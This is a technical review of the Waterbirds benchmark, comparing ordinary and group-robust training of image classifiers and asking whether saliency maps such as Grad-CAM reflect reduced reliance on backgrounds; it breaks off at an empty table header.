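# Saliency maps of Waterbirds classifiers trained with ordinary and group-robust objectives

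## The Waterbirds dataset, the training objectives and saliency maps

Waterbirds is an image dataset for studying classifiers that depend on the wrong part of a picture. Each image combines a bird from one photograph with a land or water scene from another, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images the scene nearly always matches the bird, so a classifier can do well by recognising forests and lakes. Machine-learning researchers call such a cue a spurious correlation, or a shortcut. In the test images the scene carries no information about the bird.

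Sagawa, Koh and colleagues built the dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) to test group DRO, a training method that aims to keep errors low on the images where the shortcut fails. The dataset has since become a standard benchmark for such methods. It can also be used to check saliency maps, which are heat maps of the image regions that contribute to a classifier's output. Practitioners often treat heat on the background as a sign that the classifier depends on the background, and on Waterbirds they can measure that dependence without a map.

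### Construction and group sizes

The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a set of photographs of 200 species, each with a species label and a pixel-level outline of the bird, called the bird mask. The scenes come from Places, a set of scene photographs sorted by category. Sagawa and colleagues labeled seabirds (albatross, auklet, cormorant, frigatebird, fulmar, gull, jaeger, kittiwake, pelican, puffin, tern) and waterfowl (gadwall, grebe, mallard, merganser, guillemot, Pacific loon) as waterbirds and every other species as landbirds. They then cut each bird out along its mask and pasted it onto a water scene, from the categories "ocean" and "natural lake", or a land scene, from "bamboo forest" and "broadleaf forest".

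In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are placed on water backgrounds and 95% of the landbirds on land backgrounds. Bird type and background type define four groups. The two in which they match are the majority groups, and the other two are the minority groups.

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
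| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

Sagawa and colleagues print only two of the training figures: the total of 4,795 and the 56 images of the smallest group, waterbirds on land. The full table comes from the supplement to *ExMap*, a paper on discovering groups from heat maps, and *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) gives the same group sizes. The widely used *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists the four numbers in the usual order but starts its list of groups with waterbirds on water, which would make landbirds on water the group of 56. Both assignments are consistent with the 95% rule, since 3,498 to 184 and 1,057 to 56 each satisfy it. The *ExMap* assignment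 is the correct one, because it matches the smallest group named in the original paper and because most species in CUB are landbirds.

For the test set, Sagawa and colleagues kept CUB's official test photographs and split each bird type evenly between the two backgrounds, because at training proportions the rare groups would have been too small to estimate accuracy reliably. Bird and background conflict in 2,897 of the 5,794 test images (half), compared with 240 of the 4,795 training images (5%). The researchers balanced the validation set in the same way, and they note that this makes tuning easier than it would be in practice, where the validation data would probably share the skew of the training data.

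Because of the even split, average test accuracy depends on how the groups are weighted. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the *training* set. A classifier that predicts from the background alone gets both majority groups right and both minority groups wrong, so it scores 95% on this weighted average, 50% on a plain count of test images, and 0% on the worst group. For this reason, the main metric is usually worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the four group accuracies. Roder and Schweighofer report the plain count, so their averages are not comparable with those of the original paper.

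### Errors in the labels and scenes

Some landbirds in the dataset are labelled as waterbirds. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) reported the problem in *MaskTune*, attributed it to similar species names, and released a corrected version. The mistake probably came from a plain text search for "tern", which is on the list of seabirds but also appears within "Western" and "Eastern". The list of 36 seabirds in *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021) includes exactly three landbirds with "tern" in their names: Eastern Towhee, Western Meadowlark and Western Wood Pewee. A species table in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) still marks all three as water, but marks the Green-tailed Towhee, whose name lacks the string, as land. The text search is an inference from this pattern, though it is hard to think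 of another mistake that would pick out these three birds.

The three splits contain 11,788 images of 200 species, or about 59 per species, so the three mislabeled species account for roughly 177 images. These make up 1.5% of the dataset but nearly 7% of the images labeled as waterbirds, including about 43 of the 642 test images labeled as waterbirds on land. A classifier that classified every bird by its true type would score about 93% on that group. A trained classifier can do better only by learning the three exceptions from the training labels, which contain the same error.

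The composites have a second defect, which matters more for saliency maps. Some Places scenes already contained birds, so an image labeled "landbird" may also show a waterbird. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues removed such images by hand. In the uncorrected set, the extra bird lies outside the mask, so heat on it counts as background heat even though the classifier has responded to a bird. Some scenes are also ambiguous, with a wooded shore behind a lake.

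These errors may distort accuracy less than the *MaskTune* figures suggest. After the corrections, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%, against 60% in the original paper. But *ExMap* reports 76.8% for ordinary training and Roder and Schweighofer report 74.9%, neither mentioning any correction, so most of the gap probably comes from training settings. CUB's species labels also contain errors, about 4% according to a figure cited in *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020). Many of these presumably confuse one gull or sparrow with another, which would not change the waterbird or landbird label.

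### Ordinary and group-robust training

Most work on Waterbirds starts from ResNet-50, a convolutional network with weights from earlier training on the large photograph collection ImageNet, and trains it further on the 4,795 images. The methods differ in how much each image counts. Write $\ell(\theta;(x,y))$ for the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on image $x$ with label $y$, a number that grows as the model gives the correct label a lower probability. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss over all $n$ training images:

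$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))$$

Landbirds on land make up 73% of the terms in this sum, and waterbirds on land make up 1.2%. A model can therefore keep the average low while doing badly on the rare group.

Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization) replaces the average over images by a maximum over groups. With $L_g(\theta)$ for the average loss within group $g$, the objective is

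$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \max_{g} L_g(\theta)$$

Sagawa and colleagues keep a running weight $q_g$ for each group, with the four weights summing to one, because training that jumped to the worst group at each step would be erratic. They observed such instability in an earlier algorithm. The largest group loss equals the maximum of $\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$ over all such weights, because the sum is largest when the worst group has all the weight. Each training step first multiplies every $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta L_g)$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales the weights to sum to one. It then updates the parameters to reduce the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$.

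As an example, a model that has begun to use the background classifies a batch of ten images. Six landbirds on land have a loss of 0.1 each, two waterbirds on water 0.2 each, one landbird on water 1.0, and one waterbird on land 2.0. The group DRO weights start at 0.25 each, and $\eta = 1$, a large value that makes the effect visible after one step. The table also includes group reweighting, which gives every group the same total weight.

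| Group | Images | Average loss | Weight under ERM | Weight under group reweighting | Weight under group DRO, after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 6 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Waterbirds on water | 2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Landbirds on water | 1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Waterbirds on land | 1 | 2.0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Weighted loss | | | 0.40 | 0.83 | 1.44 |

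Under ERM, each of the ten images has a weight of 0.1 in the parameter update. Under group DRO, the single waterbird on land has a weight of 0.59 and each landbird on land about 0.015, a ratio of about 40 to 1. If the losses stayed the same, a second step would raise the weight of the waterbird on land to 0.84. In real training, its loss falls as the model improves, and weight gradually shifts to whichever group then has the highest loss.

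The group DRO objective is not enough by itself, because a large network can fit all 4,795 training images almost perfectly. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, and the maximum is as small as the average. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO needed strong regularization to be effective, either a heavy penalty on large weights or very early stopping. They also added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tunable constant. At $C=2$, the best setting in their Waterbirds comparison, this term adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Small groups therefore count as the worst at a lower training loss, which compensates for the larger gap between their training and test performance. Two models trained with group DRO may differ considerably in these settings.

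Reweighting is simpler because it fixes the weights before training. In group reweighting, each image's weight is inversely proportional to the size of its group, so a waterbird on land counts 62 times as much as a landbird on land. Sagawa and colleagues get the same effect by sampling the four groups with equal probability. Class reweighting balances only the two bird types, so each waterbird counts 3.3 times as much as each landbird. The background shortcut remains, because images with matching backgrounds still make up 95% of the weight within each class. Subsampling discards images to reach balance, and making all four groups equal leaves only 4 × 56 = 224 training images.

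Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, some fixed weighting of the training losses can match group DRO. Neural networks have non-convex losses, and for that case they give a counterexample with two data points, where the worse of the two losses is 0.6 under group DRO but 1.0 under every fixed weighting.

All the group-based methods require background labels for the training images. *Just Train Twice* (2021), by Evan Liu and colleagues, describes a method of the same name that does not. It trains a model with ERM, then trains a second model with more weight on the training images that the first one misclassified. If the first model uses the background, those images will mostly come from the minority groups, so they can substitute for the missing group labels. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues note that the method is weak when the first model fits the training data too well, because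 that model then makes hardly any mistakes. The method also usually uses group labels in the validation set for tuning.

Last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues introduced as deep feature reweighting (DFR), changes much less of the network. A classifier such as ResNet-50 first turns an image into a list of features, and its final linear layer then takes a weighted sum of them to get a raw score, or logit, for each class. DFR trains the whole network with ERM, freezes everything up to the features, and refits only the final layer on held-out data with equal numbers of images from each group. The premise is that an ERM network has learned to detect birds as well as backgrounds, but its last layer gives the backgrounds too much weight. The *ExMap* supplement describes cutting every group down to the size of the smallest, fitting a logistic regression with a penalty that favours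 few non-zero weights, repeating this with 20 random subsets, and averaging the results. On the validation split, each subset has 4 × 133 = 532 images. An ERM model and its DFR counterpart thus compute identical features for any image, which matters for saliency maps that use the network's inner layers.

These methods all need images in which bird and background conflict. When Roder and Schweighofer removed the 240 minority images from training, group DRO and DFR both had lower worst-group accuracy than ERM.

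### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows how much each location in an image contributed to a classifier's logit for a chosen class. To make one, a researcher passes the image through the classifier, picks the class to explain, and computes a number for each location. Plotted as colours over the image, the numbers form a heat map. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, for example, pick the class with the highest logit, whether or not it is correct. If the model mistakes a landbird on water for a waterbird, their map shows the support for "waterbird", and a map for "landbird" may look different.

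Later comparisons involve three families of methods for computing the numbers. The input gradient is the oldest and most direct. It is the derivative of the logit with respect to each pixel, or how much the logit would change if that pixel changed very slightly. Its map has the full resolution of the image and tends to look grainy. DeepLIFT-SHAP uses a larger change, comparing the image with a set of reference images. For each reference, it takes the difference in the logit and passes that difference back through the network layer by layer until every pixel has a positive or negative share. These shares add up to the whole difference, and the final map is their average over the references.

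Grad-CAM uses one of the network's convolutional layers, usually the last, rather than the input pixels. The layer has many channels, each a coarse grid of numbers that shows where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each channel by the average gradient of the logit with respect to that channel's values, adds the weighted channels together, and sets negative values to zero. For ResNet-50 with standard-size input, the last layer's grid is 7 × 7, so the smooth blobs in published figures are enlarged from 49 numbers.

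Some methods also build on these maps, which makes errors in them more harmful. *MaskTune* uses a variant of Grad-CAM to find the highest-scoring regions of each training image, masks them, and trains for one more epoch on the masked images so that the model has to find other cues. *ExMap* clusters heat maps to recover unlabelled groups. If the maps do not highlight the regions the model relies on, *MaskTune* masks the wrong pixels and *ExMap* forms the wrong groups.

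### What Waterbirds can test

Saliency maps are hard to check on ordinary photographs because nobody knows which pixels the classifier used. Heat on the grass behind a cow may reflect a fault in the classifier or in the map. Waterbirds removes much of this uncertainty because its shortcut is known and was deliberately built in. Its masks separate the bird from the background, so a researcher can add up the heat on each. Researchers can also place the same bird on a different scene or on plain grey, or show the classifier the scene without the bird. A model's background reliance is the change in its output when only the background changes, and it can be measured without a saliency map.

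A saliency map that highlights the background proves little when there is only one classifier, because there is nothing to compare it with. Group-robust training provides a comparison. An ERM model and a group-robust model can share an architecture, starting weights and training images and still differ measurably in how much they rely on the background. A valid map should reflect that difference, so the comparison tests whether Grad-CAM and related methods assign less saliency to the background when group-robust training has reduced a classifier's reliance on it, and whether the drop in saliency is consistently related to the size of that reduction.

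## How far background reliance falls, measured without saliency maps

To judge whether a saliency map shows the effect of group-robust training, one needs to know how large that effect is. Most papers report it as a rise in worst-group accuracy, since a classifier that relies on the background makes most of its errors on images where bird and background conflict. Other tests measure background reliance more directly by removing the background, swapping it, or editing the image until the classifier's output changes, but researchers have run them on fewer models.

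### Worst-group accuracy by training objective

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, 2022) compared ERM with several group-robust methods on a ResNet-50. On Waterbirds, ERM reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% and group DRO reached 90.6%. Kirichenko and colleagues, Roder and Schweighofer, and Seo and Han (*Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, 2024) also report gains, but of different sizes.

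| Source | ERM | Group DRO | ERM with refitted last layer (DFR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izmailov and colleagues | 68.8% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Seo and Han | 76.3% | 88.0% | – |
| Roder and Schweighofer | 74.9% | 82.2% | 90.7% |

The gain from group DRO ranges from 7 to 22 points. Part of the spread probably comes from how the researchers chose which checkpoint (a saved state of the network) to keep. Izmailov and colleagues kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Roder and Schweighofer avoided using background labels for this choice and kept the one with the best ordinary validation accuracy. Their group DRO result is the lowest of the four.

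ERM results vary even more. Kirichenko and colleagues trained ERM models with eight combinations of learning rate, weight penalty, batch size and data augmentation, and worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%. Whether a model was trained with ERM or group DRO is therefore a poor guide to how much it relies on the background. Researchers who compare saliency maps have to measure background reliance in the specific models whose maps they show.

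The results for reweighting fit the explanation that the background shortcut causes the errors. In Seo and Han's experiments, class reweighting barely changed worst-group accuracy (76.1%, against 76.3% for ERM), as expected, since it keeps the correlation within each class. Group reweighting, which removes the correlation, raised it to 86.1%. The gain comes with lower accuracy on the majority groups, since a cue that is right for 95% of the training images is useful on similar images. In Kirichenko and colleagues' figures, average accuracy weighted by the training proportions is 98.1% for ERM, 93.5% for group DRO and 94.2% for DFR.

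The same gap appears with newer networks. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports 72.6% for ERM and 91.3% for DFR with CLIP, an image encoder trained on captioned pictures. With SigLIP 2, a more recent encoder of the same kind, it reports 70.3% for ERM and 92.2% for DFR.

### Tests without the background or without the bird

Low accuracy on conflicting images could mean that a classifier never learned to recognise birds. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues rebuilt Waterbirds and saved the bird and background of each image separately. This gave them foreground-only images, with the bird on plain grey, and background-only images, with the scene and no bird. They trained three ERM models on versions of the dataset in which the background matched the bird 50%, 95% or 100% of the time, and a fourth model on foreground-only images.

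| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary test images | Worst-group accuracy, foreground-only test images |
|---|---|---|
| 50% matching | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% matching | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% matching | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Foreground-only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

As the correlation between bird and background in the training data grows, accuracy on ordinary images falls sharply, while accuracy on foreground-only images barely changes. The model trained without any images that break this correlation can still recognise the birds, but the background overrides that information. It misclassifies most images in its worst group, yet correctly classifies about 94% of the same kind of bird when the background is removed.

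The fourth model shows that worst-group accuracy is an imperfect measure of the shortcut. Its training images had no scenery, so it cannot have learned to associate water with waterbirds. On ordinary images it still scores only 75.2%, about the same as the model trained at 95%. Scenery evidently lowers the accuracy of a classifier that was not trained to ignore it. The model's output changes with the background, so it relies on the background in the sense used here, but that reliance did not come from the correlation.

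Kirichenko and colleagues also inverted the task, so that the label was the scene and the bird was the misleading cue. A model trained at 95% correlation then reached 77.4% on ordinary images and 93.1% on background-only images, nearly the reverse of the original result. Networks here seem to use whatever predicts the label, with no special preference for backgrounds. However, a model trained on scenes alone still scored 91.8% when birds were added, whereas the model trained on birds alone dropped to 75.2% when scenes were added. The bird covers a small part of the picture, so adding it presumably interferes less.

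Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025) ran a more recent test in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*. Their classifier cuts an image into segments, scores each segment for named concepts, and adds up the scores. Its training loss uses no group labels, which makes it closer to ERM than to group DRO. On 1,000 Waterbirds test images, they compared the full input with the segmented foreground alone and with the rest of the image alone.

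| Group | Full input | Foreground only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.6% | 88.7% | 90.6% |
| Landbirds on water | 70.5% | 78.1% | 30.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 77.0% | 84.1% | 34.5% |
| Waterbirds on water | 98.2% | 89.3% | 97.3% |
| Average | 84.7% | 84.1% | 61.3% |

Removing the background hardly changes the average, but both majority groups lose about 9 points and both minority groups gain 7 or 8. The background had been helping the majority groups and hurting the minority groups, which the average alone doesn't show. The group names assume the dataset's usual order.

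The images used for the background-only column must still contain some information about the removed bird, because the classifier's labels depend on which bird it was. The classifier labelled 90.6% of the land scenes "landbird" when the missing bird was a landbird, but only 65.5% when it was a waterbird. The water scenes show a similar gap. The information probably survived in the outline of the filled-in region or in parts of the bird that the segmentation missed. Kirichenko and colleagues avoided this problem by saving the scene before pasting the bird onto it.

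### The background's contribution to a single image

Logits give a finer measure than accuracy, which only counts whether each prediction is right or wrong. Kirichenko and colleagues ran a Waterbirds-trained model on each ordinary test image, its foreground-only version and its background-only version, and plotted the logits against each other. The logit of the ordinary image was close to the sum of the other two. They call this logit additivity and interpret it to mean that the network processes bird and scene almost independently and adds the results in its last layer.

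Write $m$ for the waterbird logit minus the landbird logit, so that the classifier answers "waterbird" when $m$ is positive. For a bird $b$ on a scene $s$, additivity says

$$m(b, s) \approx m_F(b) + m_B(s),$$

where $m_F$ comes from the foreground-only image and $m_B$ from the background-only image. Suppose a waterbird contributes +2 and a land scene −3. The total is −1, and the classifier wrongly answers "landbird". On grey, the same bird gives +2 and the answer is right. This is how one model can score 94% on foreground-only images and 38% on ordinary ones.

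The term $m_B(s)$ measures the background's contribution to the output for one image, without a heat map. Replacing scene $s$ with $s'$ changes the output by about $m_B(s) - m_B(s')$, whichever bird is in front. Any constant offset, such as an effect of the grey fill, cancels. However, the evidence that the bird and scene contributions add together consists of scatter plots for one model, and a group DRO model might combine them differently.

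Swapping the scene directly avoids the assumption. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, keep the Waterbirds bird fixed, replace the background, and record how far the logit of the originally predicted class falls:

$$\Delta(x) = z_c(x) - z_c(x').$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x'$ is the image with the new background, and $c$ is the class predicted for $x$. A positive value means the original background supported the prediction, even if the swap doesn't change the predicted class.

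A comparison of $\Delta$ between an ERM model and a group-robust one should include every image and correct for the scale of the logits. Wang and Lu discard images on which $\Delta$ falls below a threshold, because tracing how a cue spreads through the layers requires images where the cue has an effect. If a comparison between models did the same, the robust model's average would come only from the images on which it still uses the background. Scale matters because doubling all of a model's logits doubles $\Delta$ without changing any prediction, and group DRO is usually used with a heavy penalty on large weights, which tends to shrink logits. Dividing the effect of swapping the scene by the effect of swapping the bird removes the scale.

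### Why most of the gain is in the last layer

Group-robust training could improve a network's features or the weights its last layer gives them. To separate the two effects, Izmailov and colleagues took networks trained with different objectives and retrained all their last layers in the same way, so remaining differences in accuracy reflect the features.

| Training of the network | Original last layer | Refitted last layer |
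|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 90.6% | 90.0% |

After refitting, group DRO's lead of 21.8 points disappears and its network ends up 1.1 points behind, which suggests that its features do not represent birds better. Refitting also does not improve the group DRO model, which suggests that its last layer was already close to the best available for its features. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO succeeds mostly by weighting features better. They found the same pattern for group and class reweighting, and on other image and text datasets.

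Group DRO models that are trained for too long support this explanation. The researchers tested the best and last checkpoints from a range of runs. Most of the last checkpoints had poor worst-group accuracy, and refitting the last layer recovered much of the lost accuracy. The network still had the bird features after the extra training but weighted them less well. This is probably because it eventually fits even the minority images almost perfectly, so the group DRO objective no longer pushes down the weight on the background. A group DRO model can therefore finish training with much of the background reliance that the method was supposed to remove.

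Results from Kirichenko and colleagues also suggest that background reliance comes largely from the last layer. The eight ERM settings had worst-group accuracy between 24.1% and 76.5%, and refitting the last layer raised all of them to between 88.0% and 93.1%. Retraining deeper parts of the network on the same balanced data did not help further. Worst-group accuracy was 93.1% for the last layer alone, 93.1% for the last two layers and 90.7% for the last block. Retraining everything from scratch gave 35.6%, which mainly reflects how little a network can learn from a few hundred images.

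Equal accuracy after refitting shows that the two networks' features contain about equally usable information about birds, but not that the features are the same or that either network has stopped representing the background. Izmailov and colleagues tested how well a linear classifier could identify the type of background from a network's features. Using the features of one ERM network, the classifier reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4%. Across networks, training on Waterbirds did not consistently make the background easier or harder to identify. DFR leaves the background features unchanged, which is a problem for Grad-CAM and other maps built on inner layers.

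### A counterfactual test of three models

*Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2023) compares a baseline, a group DRO model and a Just Train Twice model without using saliency maps or relying on accuracy. The method edits an image until the bird classifier's output changes, then uses a second classifier to check whether the background changed too.

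The editing uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Starting from the compressed version of a picture that the model classifies as a waterbird, the method moves the numbers in the direction that lowers the waterbird score. It stops when the score has dropped by 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, or when the score begins to rise again. The reconstructed picture is a counterfactual: a similar image with less of whatever the classifier was using. Separate classifiers for water and land backgrounds then score the pictures before and after. The relative change is

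$$\text{relative change} = \frac{\text{change in the background classifier's score}}{\text{change in the bird classifier's score}}.$$

If the edit removes only bird features, a perfect water classifier's score should not change, and the value is 0. If the edit removes water, the waterbird and water scores both fall, and the value approaches 1. The sign reverses for the land classifier, because the picture looks more like land as the waterbird score falls.

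| Model | Relative change, water | Relative change, land | AUC for bird type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.35 | −0.36 | 0.69 |
| Group DRO | 0.25 | −0.22 | 0.92 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.42 | −0.43 | 0.65 |

The relative changes are averages over 4,097 test images. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a random waterbird higher than a random landbird. Cohen and colleagues computed it on images in which bird and background conflict. Group DRO reduced the relative change by 29% for water and 39% for land. The Just Train Twice model did worse than the baseline on every measure, although the paper's abstract lists it among the methods for which the test detects a reduction. Just Train Twice normally performs well on Waterbirds, with a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% in the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, so this model probably came from a failed training run. It is still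 useful because its ranking in the test reflected its behavior rather than the name of its training method.

The ranking is more reliable than the size of the reduction. Cohen and colleagues note that their autoencoder, trained on a broad collection of photographs, had trouble altering the features of these images, and a counterfactual can only include edits the autoencoder can make. They also trained the background classifiers on Waterbirds images. If they used the skewed training split, those classifiers probably learned to use the bird as well, as the networks in the inverted task did. A "water" score would then fall when an edit removed only bird features. The 0.25 for group DRO may therefore overstate how much the model still uses the background, and the true reduction could be larger than 29%.

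### Why worst-group accuracy is only a proxy

The invented example below uses additive logits to show how worst-group accuracy can rise while background reliance stays the same. A waterbird contributes +2 to the difference $m$ and a landbird −5, while a water scene contributes +3 and a land scene −3. The classifier misclassifies waterbirds on land, and any of three changes corrects this.

| Classifier | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Effect of swapping the scene | Same, relative to the effect of swapping the bird |
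|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 (wrong) | −2 (right) | 6 | 0.86 |
| Threshold moved by 1.5 in favour of "waterbird" | +0.5 (right) | −0.5 (right) | 6 | 0.86 |
| Better bird features: waterbird contributes +4 | +1 (right) | −2 (right) | 6 | 0.67 |
| Less weight on the background: scenes contribute ±1 | +1 (right) | −4 (right) | 2 | 0.29 |

All three changes raise accuracy on waterbirds on land from 0% to 100%, but only the last reduces the effect of swapping the scene. Better bird features do lower the background's share of the decision, but by much less.

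Seo and Han demonstrate the threshold effect on real models. They multiply each class's score by a factor chosen on the validation set, which with two classes is equivalent to moving the decision threshold. This raised the worst-group accuracy of their ERM models from 76.3% to 81.6%, nearly half of the way to group DRO's 88.0%. The network itself is unchanged, so swapping the background changes its logits by exactly as much as before, and the saliency map for a given class logit also stays the same.

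A second version of the method sorts images into 20 clusters by their features and chooses separate factors for each cluster. This brought ERM to 89.3%, slightly above unmodified group DRO. If some clusters consist mostly of land scenes and others mostly of water scenes, the factors can offset the background's contribution, so the final decisions depend on it less. The network itself is still the ERM network, so whether background reliance has fallen depends on whether one counts the correction as part of the classifier.

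Stronger bird features can raise worst-group accuracy about as much as group-robust training does. When Izmailov and colleagues replaced the ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt Large, a newer convolutional network with more extensive pretraining, plain ERM reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.9%. This is 20 points above their ERM ResNet-50 and close to their group DRO model. Some of the increase may come from lower reliance on the background, but accuracy alone is not enough to determine how much.

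Most of the bird features in these networks also come from pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues fitted only the last layer of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on balanced validation data, without using the Waterbirds training set, and reached 88.2%. Kirichenko and colleagues got 88.7% in a similar experiment. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds without pretraining, ERM scored 6.9%, and refitting the last layer raised this only to 53.9%. The finding that ERM and group DRO learn equally good features is therefore less surprising on this dataset, because both methods start with features that are nearly sufficient. For ConvNeXt Large, fitting the last layer gave 94.0% before any training on Waterbirds and 94.3% after it. Its pretraining data include many of the Waterbirds bird types as separate classes, and Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds accuracy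 as a main measure of feature learning.

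## The case that saliency maps show the fall

Papers that introduce a robust training method for Waterbirds often include a figure with several models' heat maps of the same picture. The heat covers trees or water in the ERM model's map and the bird in the robust model's map. At face value, these figures show the same fall in background reliance that accuracy tests and background swaps measure.

Grad-CAM's design gives some reason to trust the maps. It weights channels by their gradients, so a channel that responds to water adds heat only to the extent that it raises the logit. If training makes the logit less sensitive to that channel, the channel should add less heat.

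Maps might also distinguish models with the same accuracy figures. Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, describe three models that could all do badly on landbirds over water. One uses the whole water scene, and another uses a single object in it, such as a ship. The third uses the bird but misclassifies it, perhaps because birds over water are more often in flight. Only the first two rely on the background, and a map that showed which region each model used would reveal the difference.

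### Grad-CAM maps of ERM and robust models

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows saliency maps for ERM, group DRO itself, and the paper's new method, SCER. SCER adds two terms to the worst-group loss, both computed from the average features of each group. One penalizes the last layer for using the direction in which the same bird type differs between backgrounds, and the other rewards it for using the direction in which the two bird types differ on the same background.

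The ERM heat spreads across the whole image, much of it on the background. The group DRO heat is concentrated on parts of the bird, and Park and colleagues describe it as capturing the object only partially. The SCER heat covers the body, head, wings and tail. This order matches the worst-group accuracies in their main comparison: 69.1% for ERM, 78.6% for group DRO and 91.2% for SCER. Group DRO's accuracy is a little under halfway from ERM's to SCER's, so one would hope to see an intermediate map.

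The match is weaker than it looks because Park and colleagues took the ERM and group DRO accuracies from an earlier benchmark, and the models behind the maps may have scored differently. In a separate comparison, they cite 90.7% for group DRO with early stopping, only one point below SCER in the same setting. If the mapped model was that accurate, its partial coverage of the bird would need another explanation. A classifier can also recognise a gull from its head alone, so heat on only part of the bird doesn't imply that the classifier also relied on the background.

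Four other papers compare maps without including group DRO. In *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2023), the robust model differs from the ERM model only in its last layer. The method, LFR, runs the ERM model on held-out images and assumes that confident mistakes come from the minority groups and confident correct answers from the majority groups. It then refits the last layer on equal numbers of each, about 120 images in total for Waterbirds. After refitting, the heat moves from the background to the bird on both majority and minority images. The map can change even though the features stay the same, because Grad-CAM weights its channels by gradients that pass through the last layer.

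The same figures include an intermediate case, automatic feature reweighting (AFR), which also refits the last layer, giving more weight to images on which the ERM model had little confidence in the correct label. Its maps still show strong heat on the background. At the standard 95% correlation, AFR's worst-group accuracy was about 77%, compared with 71.3% for ERM and 86.9% for LFR. AFR's small gain over ERM therefore came with a small change in its maps. Ghaznavi and colleagues suggest that AFR's loss keeps the last layer too close to its ERM starting point.

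*UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (Mitchell, Martínez del Rincón and McLaughlin, 2024) compares saliency maps from ERM and a method called ULE on randomly selected test images. The ERM heat falls on the background and the ULE heat on the bird. Four additional columns show images that the ERM model misclassifies, again with its heat on the background. These are helpful because they connect the position of the heat to an error that the background would explain.

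However, ULE's training makes such a difference in the maps likely. The method trains two models in parallel. A "student" learns normally and picks up the shortcut, while a "teacher" has an extra loss term that pushes its gradients to be the opposite of the student's. For a ResNet, Mitchell and colleagues take the student's gradients at the output of the final convolutional block, where Grad-CAM usually takes them too. The maps may therefore differ because the loss acts on the gradients that Grad-CAM uses. ULE's worst-group accuracy of 89.0%, against a published 60.0% for ERM, is better evidence than the maps that the model's behavior changed.

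*Causal Feature Alignment* (CFA), by Venkataramani, Dutta and colleagues, does the opposite of last-layer retraining. It freezes the last layer of an ERM model and retrains everything below it. For a subset of training images, it pushes the features of the full image toward those the ERM model computes for the bird alone. Worst-group accuracy rises from 74% to 93%. On a new test set with backgrounds such as mountains and dams, CFA still scores 93%, while DFR falls from 92% to 84%. In saliency maps for a few random test images, the heat moves from the background to the bird.

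*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (Ghosal and Li, 2023) compares saliency maps from two robust methods, SSA and the newer PG-DRO. Both use a smaller labelled set to predict the background label of each training image. SSA treats the prediction as certain, while PG-DRO keeps the probabilities, so an image given a 70% probability of water and 30% of land counts toward both groups in those proportions. In a few examples that Ghosal and Li call representative, the PG-DRO maps highlight the birds' claws, wings and beaks, while saliency in the SSA maps tends to be higher on the background.

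This result fits poorly with the view that saliency maps closely track a model's reliance on the background. Worst-group accuracy is 63.2% for ERM, 89.0% for SSA and 91.0% for PG-DRO, so SSA achieves more than nine tenths of PG-DRO's gain over ERM. If the maps tracked reliance closely, SSA's should look much like PG-DRO's. Either the examples come from the few images on which the two models differ, or Grad-CAM can show a large contrast between models that behave similarly.

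| Source | Models with maps | Reported worst-group accuracy | Images shown | Layers the new method trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
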